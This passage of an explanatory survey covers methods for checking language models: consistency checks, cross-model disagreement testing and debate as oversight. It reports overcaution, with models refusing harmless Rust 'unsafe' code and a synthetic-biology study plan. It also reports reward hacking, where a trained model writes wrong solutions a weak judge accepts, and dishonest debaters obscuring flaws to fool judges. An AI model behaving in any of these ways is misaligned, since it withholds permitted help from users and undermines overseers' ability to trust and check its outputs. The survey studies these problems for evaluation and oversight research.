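|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Almost any question | A way to reword questions and compare answers |
| Negation | Yes-or-no questions | A way to write the opposite question |
| Laws of probability | Forecasts of yes-or-no events | A way to combine questions, and a threshold |
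| Monotonicity | Quantities that can only rise or only fall | Knowledge of the direction |
| Board symmetry | Chess positions without pawns or castling | Knowledge of chess |

A language model can now do most of the rewording and combining, but the new questions still need to be checked for the intended relation, since a bad paraphrase produces a false alarm. On some tasks, even a good synonym can change the correct answer. Cho and colleagues point out that "tallest building" and "highest building" should lead to the same answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the score for how positive the review is. Inserting words and changing capital letters caused few false alarms across the four tasks they tested.

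Comparing the answers is easy if they are probabilities or fixed labels. Free text requires one of the comparison methods described earlier, which make the same mistakes here. Cho and colleagues used embeddings and chose the thresholds after inspecting sample answers by hand. In question answering, 31% of their false alarms occurred because this method failed to treat "unknown" and similar replies as equivalent.

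### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to consistency checks is that a model can pass them and still be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how often this happens with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, including rewording, translation and negation. For each type of change, they made three variants and scored the agreement among the four answers, including the answer to the original question, from 0 to 1, adjusting for changes that should alter the answer. Of all wrong answers, 60% had a score of at least 0.8.

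Zhang and colleagues also stress that 78% of these consistent errors were identical across all the variants, but this follows from their scoring. If one of the four answers to a multiple-choice question differs, the score falls to 0.59, so an error counts as consistent only if all four match. The 78% is the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions (942 of 1,213).

Inconsistency still helped identify wrong answers. About 34% of the answers with a score below 0.8 were wrong, compared with 6% of the rest. Discarding the inconsistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

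Fluri and colleagues claim only that failing a check proves an error, and accept that passing one proves nothing. Paleka and colleagues concede that a forecaster could pass the paraphrase and negation checks by answering 50% to everything. They reply that it is hard to pass many different checks without a coherent picture of the world. For example, a forecaster that always answers 50% fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

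A developer could also train a model to be consistent, which might hide its errors without fixing them. But in some experiments, such training has also improved accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for consistency across paraphrases raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, and suggests that this is because right answers recur across wordings more often than invented ones. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) gives a similar explanation for gains from training for consistency across languages. Qwen2.5 14B's answers had an average entropy of 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong, so combining languages gives more weight to the right answers.

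The paper on paraphrases concedes that its method can produce consistent wrong answers, but argues that these are better than inconsistent ones because they are more predictable. They are worse for error detection, however, because comparing them reveals no conflict.

Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts. The table shows how each changed the Brier score and violations of the rule that probabilities must add up to 1 across a set of outcomes when exactly one of them must happen.

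| Correction | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the forecasts with the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Use a language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Combine ten runs of the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |

Neither of the two methods that removed every violation improved accuracy as much as repeating the question, and one of them made the forecasts worse. The trained model did best, but it also learned from the outcomes of past events, so its gain doesn't show that consistency alone improves accuracy. Without the forecaster's reasoning, the improvement shrank to 2.7%.

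Improving a model's results on one check often doesn't improve its results on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to remove arbitrage on particular checks, but this didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a model to forecast reduced its arbitrage score on "P and Q" questions by 75% but made its results on the negation check worse.

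Developers who train on some checks should therefore test on others. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having a second model look for checks that the trained model is likely to fail.

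## Finding the prompts on which models disagree

Comparing models is most useful on prompts where their responses differ, but nobody knows in advance which prompts those are. Handwritten tests cover only the problems people have already thought of. Disagreement-based testing instead runs several models on many prompts, and people inspect only those where the responses differ.

### Origins

The idea comes from software engineering, where it is called differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company Digital tested compilers. They generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that compiler might have a bug, and the engineers didn't have to work out the right result beforehand. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) applies the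 same principle to code that language models write. If two programs for the same task produce different outputs from the same input, at least one contains a bug.

The engineers testing C compilers ran into problems that recur with language models. Two compilers can give different results that are both correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open. Poor tests waste effort, since a file of random characters rarely gets past a compiler's first stage. Developers often dismissed the bugs with "Nobody would do that", because customers don't write random programs.

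*Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed a related method. Several models learn from the same data, and the algorithm then picks the question they disagree on most as the next one to learn from.

### Stress-testing a model specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind on language models in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The researchers expected models to respond differently where a specification is vague or contradicts itself, so they used disagreement to look for such places.

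"Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models" built its prompts from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". For each of 150,000 random pairs of values, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o3 wrote a question that forces a trade-off between the two. A neutral question often allows a bland response, so two more versions were also generated, each slanted strongly towards one of the values. Over 410,000 prompts remained after refusals and incomplete outputs were removed. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without any caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

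Twelve models responded to every prompt: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. That makes almost five million responses, far too many for people to read.

To compare the responses, Zhang and colleagues scored how strongly each one favoured each of the two values. Asking a model directly for a number gave unreliable results, so they split the task into two steps. First, Claude 4 Opus read the neutral question and both slanted versions, then wrote a scale for each value describing seven ways of responding, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour). A model then matched every response to a position on both scales.

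The disagreement among a group of models M on a prompt x is the larger of two standard deviations:

D(x, M) = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2).

Suppose four models respond to the cloud prompt, where doing as the user asks conflicts with the company's interests. Two write the confident paragraph and score 5 for doing as asked, while the other two insist on caveats and score 1. The mean is 3 and every score differs from it by 2, so the standard deviation is 2. For the company's interests, the scores are 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of √(2/4), or about 0.71. The disagreement is the larger of the two standard deviations, 2.

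Zhang and colleagues counted a disagreement as high if it was at least 1.5, so the example qualifies. It would not have qualified if they had averaged the two standard deviations, because the models' similar scores on the second value would have partly offset their split on the first. The cut-off guarantees that at least two models are three or more points apart, which is the distance from neutral to either end of the scale. But in a group of twelve, it usually misses cases where only one model differs from the rest. If eleven models score 0 and one scores 5, the standard deviation is 1.38.

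About 300,000 of the prompts were distinct enough to draw different behaviour from the models. On more than 70,000 of these, most of the models' responses diverged substantially.

### Whether disagreement pointed to errors

To find out whether these disagreements involved errors, Zhang and colleagues checked responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, which was the only detailed one available to the public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judges. Each judge received the whole specification, a prompt and one response, and labelled the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response failed if at least two judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for three samples of 1,000 prompts.

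| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random prompts | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The specification served as the standard for when a model should help and when it should decline. At least one response failed this standard on 82% of the prompts where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, so high disagreement was a good sign of error. On the other 18%, all the responses passed despite being very different. For example, when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The specification doesn't require such suggestions.

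Zhang and colleagues were most interested in prompts on which all five models failed, because if five very different responses all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable response. All five failed on 9.7% of the prompts with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement. One prompt that all five failed was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. A response that stressed fairness and one that stressed the market both broke the rule to "assume an objective point of view". In other prompts, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicted with safety rules, so the models broke a rule whether they helped or refused.

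"Failed" is slightly misleading here because it includes responses that the judges found ambiguous. The judges also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of 5,000 responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each objected to about 36%. In one case, a model provided a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had requested. o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omissions broke the rules on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different readings of the specification, not to oversights.

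The failure rate depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts were combined. If an objection from any one judge had been enough to count as a failure, all five models would have failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement prompts instead of 9.7%. Also, o3 was both a judge and one of the five models, so the judges were not fully independent of the models they judged.

Some disagreements exposed mistakes by individual models. When a user asked for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language where "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term, several larger models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless. Claude 4 Opus, which had an extra filter for biological risks, wouldn't provide a study plan for synthetic biology.

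Zhang and colleagues searched separately for responses that were at least four points away from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most of these outliers. Grok 4 complied with requests that most models resisted, such as telling an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused requests that most models accepted, such as writing a comforting letter in the voice of the user's dead father. The majority was arguably right in both examples, but an outlier can also be the only good response.

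This method, like any comparison of models, misses errors that all the models share. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that these refusals violated the specification, under which "no topic is off limits" and models should write a similar document for a tobacco company.

This test needed a great deal of task-specific setup, but models did most of it. They wrote the 410,000 questions and the scoring rubrics, with Claude 4 Opus producing a new rubric for each trade-off from the same few instructions. Automation makes a test this large practical, but a bad rubric can still create or hide a disagreement, and no person checks each one. The scoring instructions also showed the model's name above each response, so a model's reputation could have influenced its scores. The test could find disagreements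 without a written policy, but deciding which of them involved errors required one.

### Comparing two models on ordinary prompts

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used ordinary prompts and didn't decide in advance which differences to measure. They took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and collected one response to each from two models. Their method then has four steps:

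1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads both responses to a prompt and lists the differences between them, such as "Model A is more verbose".
2. A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each difference into an embedding, and groups similar ones. Without the placeholder, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" might end up in separate groups.
3. Gemini summarises each group as a single claim, such as "provides short and concise answers".
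4. The program restores the names and attributes the behaviour to whichever model most of the differences in the group point to. It discards the group if that share is below 65%.

The method adapts *VibeCheck* (2024), which also uses a language model to propose qualitative differences, or "vibes". *VibeCheck* tests whether judges agree about each vibe, and whether vibes reveal which model wrote a response and predict which response people prefer. Both methods need only the models' responses, whereas the tool in Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) needs access to their internals.

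Kempf and colleagues tested each claim on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, read both responses without knowing which model had written them and decided which one showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did. Suppose the judge picks the expected model on a prompts and the other model on b prompts, out of n. Then

frequency = (a + b) / n

accuracy = a / (a + b).

Frequency is how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy is how reliably it comes from the expected model. An earlier measure, equivalent to (a − b)/n, lost information by combining the two. A behaviour that appears on 50 of 500 prompts and always comes from the expected model scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears on all 500 also scores 0.1 if the judge picks the expected model 275 times and the other model 225 times, barely better than chance.

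The first experiment compared Qwen2.5 7B with a copy trained on examples of risky financial advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on other subjects too. The method correctly reported that the copy "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The judge noticed this behaviour on only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), and it came from the copy every time (an accuracy of 100%). Someone who read a few dozen responses could easily have missed it. The method also found that the copy made up facts more often and gave much shorter responses, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

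The second experiment compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025, and found that the preview used tables far more often, a change Google had not documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tables, which appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's. This is a difference in behaviour, but it isn't a conflict. The claims about Gemini were also less accurate, averaging 63% compared with more than 87% in the experiments with deliberately altered models, possibly because successive versions of a commercial model differ more subtly.

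In the third experiment, the method failed to detect that a copy of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. It detected only shorter answers, repetition and invented facts, which were side effects of the training. A rival method that analyses the responses with another model's internal features also missed the assumption.

The prompts were the main problem. The copy did show the assumption when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 responses to each of these from both models. Fewer than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent. It classified "especially for women" as a sign of the assumption in one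 piece of travel advice but as neutral in an almost identical piece.

### Groups of prompts with the same disagreement

Disagreements often share a subject, so looking at them in groups can reveal more than reading them one at a time. In *When LLMs Disagree*, Ingram, Banerjee and Fox (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B decide which of 46,573 research abstracts were relevant to three of the United Nations' development goals. The models agreed on 83.6% of the decisions. When they disagreed, a simple classifier could predict from the abstract's words which model had called it relevant, with an AUROC above 0.74. On poverty, for instance, Llama tended to include papers about health services, and Qwen papers about inequality and tax.

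Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *PromptSplit*, find such groups automatically. Their method treats two exchanges as similar only if both the prompts and the responses are similar:

similarity = (similarity of the prompts) × (similarity of the responses).

It then looks for groups of similar exchanges that are common with one model and rare with the other. All the similarities come from embeddings, so the method doesn't need a judge.

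In a comparison of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, one group consisted of questions about who played a character in a film or television series. Qwen3 answered "Morgan Freeman" to all four examples that Lotfian and colleagues print, including one about Jessie in *Saved by the Bell*. Grouping the questions shows that Qwen3 falls back on the same name when it lacks the answer, which a single wrong answer would not reveal. Gemma 3 was also wrong on all four, but gave a different name each time. In another group, Qwen3 named George Washington as the second US president, while Gemma 3 correctly named John Adams.

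### Provocative and ordinary prompts

The two main studies differ in most parts of their design, not only in their prompts.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Over 410,000 that force a trade-off | 1,000 from real users |
| Models in each comparison | Twelve, or a smaller group | Two |
| Differences they can find | How strongly responses favour two chosen values | Any difference that recurs |
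| Output | Prompts with high disagreement | Claims about each model, with frequencies |
| Scorer sees the models' names | Yes | No |

Prompts that provoke disagreement are better than a random sample for finding rare problems, because they can target the situations in which those problems are likely. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Even if the behaviour appears once or twice, that is probably too few examples to form a group.

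But provocative prompts can't show how common a problem is in normal use. The researchers designed the 300,000 prompts to provoke disagreement, so high disagreement on more than 70,000 of them doesn't mean that models disagree strongly on about a quarter of what users ask. A developer could reply to many of these prompts, as McKeeman's colleagues did, that nobody would ask that. Ordinary prompts avoid this objection, and the rate of disagreement on them is meaningful for the users who wrote them, though WildChat's users may differ from those of, say, a medical chatbot.

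Which prompts to try first depends on the purpose. Someone checking an update to a model can start with prompts from its users to see what has changed for them. Generating prompts for a particular failure is also worthwhile if that failure would be serious. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts this way for behaviours like the gender assumption, but they don't consider their method well enough tested to serve as a safety audit by itself.

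### Choosing which responses to check

Disagreement can also help people choose a model when they can check only a few responses, because even a hard question doesn't help to distinguish the candidates if they all give the same response.

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) selects the prompts on which two models' responses are least similar and has people pick the better response. The selection also favours prompts that differ from those already chosen, since otherwise it may keep finding the same kind of failure. Feng and colleagues point out that very different responses can both be good or both be bad, so people may also declare a tie.

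Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, improve on this by concentrating on the models that are still likely to be the best. Their program chooses the question q with the lowest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ pₖ s(rⱼ, rₖ),

where pⱼ is the current probability that model j is the best, rⱼ is its response to q, and s is the similarity of two responses. A person then supplies the correct answer, and the program raises the probability of the models whose responses were closest to it.

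Suppose models A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. On one question, A and B agree and C differs. Each model's similarity to itself contributes 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42, and the agreement between A and B adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40, for a total of 0.82. On another question, A and C agree and B differs, so the total is 0.42 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.52. The program chooses the second question, which has the lower total because it separates the two most probable models.

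Durmazkeser and colleagues tested this on 23 datasets with responses from 156 models. Their program needed 15% to 82% fewer correct answers to identify the best model than the strongest alternative. On 17 datasets, that alternative was a simpler rule that picks the questions with the least agreement among all the models, so plain disagreement is a useful guide. The simpler rule did better at first on six datasets. These tests used reliable reference answers, and the gains could be smaller with human preferences or an LLM judge. The program also needs a suitable measure of similarity, which was exact match for some tasks and word overlap or embeddings for others. For questions that arrive one at a time, *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) includes a simple version of the idea as a baseline, which requests correct answers at random but only for questions on which the models' answers differ substantially.

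Results on prompts selected for disagreement are easy to misread. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, which score responses so that developers can use the scores in training. For every two reward models, they selected the ten pairs of responses on which the models' preferences differed most, 450 in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which response in each pair was better. The best reward model agreed with Claude 91.6% of the time and the worst 24.9%.

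The ten rates can rank the reward models, but they don't estimate how often each model is wrong about ordinary responses. The worst model, for example, isn't necessarily wrong about three-quarters of them. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, Claude must agree with exactly one model, so the average rate has to be close to 50% however good the models are. Here it was 50%. The ranking differed substantially from the one on an established benchmark.

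Checking only disagreements also misses errors that the models share. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a paper on analysing public comments, avoids this by having people read comments on which the models agree as well. It sorts comments into four categories by how four models labelled them: the same main argument from all four, two different arguments, three or more, or a split over whether the writer supports the proposal. People then read ten comments from each category. They are instructed not to change their own label just because several models gave the same one.

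## Using debate to settle which response is right

Someone who knows the subject can settle a conflict by checking both responses. When nobody has the knowledge or the time, debate may help. Two models each defend a different response and criticise the other, and a judge, who may know less than either model, decides which is right.

### How a debate works

A debate over two conflicting responses usually has these steps:

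1. Each debater receives the question, both responses and an instruction to defend one of them. The debaters can be two copies of the same model.
2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each debater reads the other's argument and writes a reply. This step can be repeated.
4. If there is a source text, a program searches it for every passage the debaters quote and marks whether it found the exact words.
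5. The judge reads the transcript and chooses a response.
6. The judge decides again with the debaters' arguments in the opposite order. If the verdict changes, the order influenced it.

This version mostly follows *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Their debates had three rounds, and they limited each argument to 150 words because LLM judges tend to favour longer ones.

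Extra rounds give debaters more chances to expose a false claim, but they may not be worth adding. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), judges did about as well without rebuttals. In contrast, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that a rebuttal helped in training a model with an especially weak judge.

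Whoever designs the debate also has to decide whether to assign sides. A model that has to defend a false answer may produce misleading arguments, but if both debaters can choose, the correct response may have no defender. Elasky and colleagues let one model propose an answer and a critic agree or disagree with it.

Suppose one response gives 1911 as the year a ship sank, and another gives 1912. The debaters have a long inquiry report that the judge has no time to read. One debater quotes "She left Bristol for the last time on 28 December 1911", and the other quotes "She struck the reef on 3 January 1912 and sank within the hour". The program finds both passages in the report. The judge sees that the 1911 passage gives only the departure date, and chooses 1912. If the debater for 1911 had invented the passage "She sank in December 1911", the program would have marked it as missing.

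The program checks only that a passage exists. If the next sentence of the report withdraws the claim, the opposing debater has to quote that sentence. If the report is wrong, the debate will probably reach the wrong answer too.

### The theory and the problem of hidden flaws

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A complete argument may be far too long for a human judge to read, but an opponent can direct the judge to the one false step.

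One of their examples is counting the primes below 1,000, of which there are 168. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims there are 170. She must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above. At least one of these counts must be wrong, so her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about ten splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had given the correct count, Bob would have had no half with a wrong count to pick.

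Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In a small experiment they also ran, two programs competed to convince a classifier of handwritten digits by revealing pixels from each image. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

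The main objection is that Bob may be unable to find the false step. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for either side to check. Both may know that the argument contains a mistake without knowing where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened naturally in earlier experiments.

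One reply is to make debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the honest side then has the advantage even with limited computing power. But this requirement gives up the main benefit of the prime-number debate, which is that debaters never have to write most of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues still have Alice, the prover, divide her claim into subclaims, but they change Bob's task. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. Bob wins if Alice can't show that his estimates are wrong, so he no longer has to find the flaw.

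Suppose Alice's argument depends on 100 independent steps all being true, and one is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives every step a probability of 99%. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument fails. Alice can't point to a substantial error in Bob's estimates because 99 of the 100 steps are true.

The price is that an honest argument of the same kind may also lose. The method therefore guarantees that an honest Alice can win only if she has a "stable" argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. (An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and they have since corrected it.)

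Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, simplify the method by letting Bob object that an argument is too sensitive. In their example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice lists 66 supporting papers but the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 on her list are wrong. Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding a wrong one each time he checks a random paper from the list, and about a 95% chance in ten checks. If Alice lists only 50, a single wrong one overturns the claim, and Bob might have to check them all. Under the new rules, he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

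This protocol guarantees that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whereas the 2025 version guarantees only that an honest Bob wins on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. But these theorems assume idealised debaters, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) lists as an open problem whether debates between real language models need as few checks by the judge as they do in theory.

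### How much debate helps judges

Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and quotations. One GPT-4 Turbo debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a tempting wrong one. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge asked questions.

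| Judge | Accuracy without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, because the debater with the correct answer benefited more. Judges became less accurate when a single consultant was made more persuasive. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that debate could keep working as models improve.

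The judges in this test lacked information that the debaters could quote to them. Another experiment in 2024, also led by Zachary Kenton, had stronger models debate maths, coding and logic questions with weaker models as judges, and no text was hidden from the judge. The gains over consultancy were smaller, according to Elasky and colleagues, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

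Elasky and colleagues' own experiment helps explain the mixed results. Their judges saw the whole problem and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The table shows how adding a critic changed the judges' macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone: debater / judge (%) | Change in macro-F1 |
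|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. A large gap in problem-solving ability wasn't enough for debate to help, as the last row shows. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. This rule is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs. Testing it on a new pair also requires a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.

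In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate for three rounds on topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
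| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People's accuracy improved with debate but not with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Their starting accuracy was low partly because, by design, about half began with a false belief about the subject. Even after the debate, they did only modestly better than guessing. Most of the models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could lead them to wrong answers.

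However, the people judging were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of their judgments after the debate were correct. Among judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were 27.6% of the total, 75.0% were correct. Someone using debate could therefore leave a conflict unresolved when the judge is unsure.

Debate may also make it harder for a model to learn to fool its judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7% against 72.6%), but the model maintained it, which matters when there is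 no answer key to show when to stop training.

### Generating a contradictory claim

Debate can also test a single response if a model first writes an opposing claim. *CSMAD* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Amazon for checking product descriptions. Given the claim "Chairs with cotton seats are durable", a language model writes a contradictory one, such as "Chairs with cotton seats wear and tear fast". An NLI model then checks whether the two contradict each other. If they don't, the program uses a plain negation of the original claim instead.

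Two copies of a model then each judge one of the claims, and neither has to defend a claim it thinks is false. If one accepts and the other rejects, they agree about the original. If both accept or both reject, they disagree, so they exchange reasons for up to two rounds. If they still disagree, a judge decides.

In a sample of 300, the model's freely written claims contradicted the original 78% of the time, but only 63% for precise numbers. The NLI check and the fallback raised the overall rate to 96%. Some contradictory claims can still both be false, in which case both copies would be right to reject their claims, and the debate would start even though neither had made a mistake.

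With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the method had a macro-F1 of 84.3 on general yes-or-no questions and 77.6 on scientific claims, each two points above the best rival method. It also used 28% fewer tokens than that rival. Gupta and colleagues compared it with other forms of debate and self-checking, but not with a simple vote.

### Debate compared with a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested a form of debate without a judge or assigned sides. Five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A program then takes the most common final answer. The obvious comparison is with the most common of the five original answers.

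Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.0% with one answer, 73.8% with the best of nine debate set-ups and 76.9% with a vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting's lead over debate for Qwen comes from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best debate set-up scored 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen's averages are almost equal (73.4% for debate and 73.2% for voting), but Llama still does better with a vote. Debate also takes more computation, since two rounds of revision require ten extra answers.

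Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each copy treats the others' answers as votes. Suppose a copy's belief has a weight of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it gives the correct answer with a probability of 3/5, or 60%. It reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being correct. On average, three are correct and two are wrong, and adding them to the weights gives

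(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%.

Any one debate may move the belief up or down, but the average stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from round to round.

However, the theorem gives a careful proof no more weight than a guess, so it leaves out what debate is supposed to contribute. A copy that recognised good arguments would switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Choi and colleagues show how much this could help by using the answer key to preserve every correct answer, which raised Qwen's average to 82–84%. When they instead had copies keep any answer that matched the majority, which doesn't require the key, debate improved but still didn't beat the vote.

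Evidence for debate comes mainly from groups of different models. In the master's thesis *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) had four different models criticise one another's answers to 100 questions about common misconceptions. The group improved over four rounds, but not when the criticism was irrelevant or when each model revised alone. Groups of four identical models didn't improve. In a later test with eight varied critics, Gemma 3 4B went from 51% to 77% in five rounds, but the larger Gemma 3 27B went only from 72% to 73%.

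Pecher's results don't show that debate beats voting, because the experiments had no vote for comparison and a weak model can improve simply by copying stronger ones. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped panels of seven mixed judges (58.3% to 64.3%) but not panels of seven copies of one model (50.9% to 48.1%). They tested voting only on identical models, so neither study compared debate with voting in the same mixed group.

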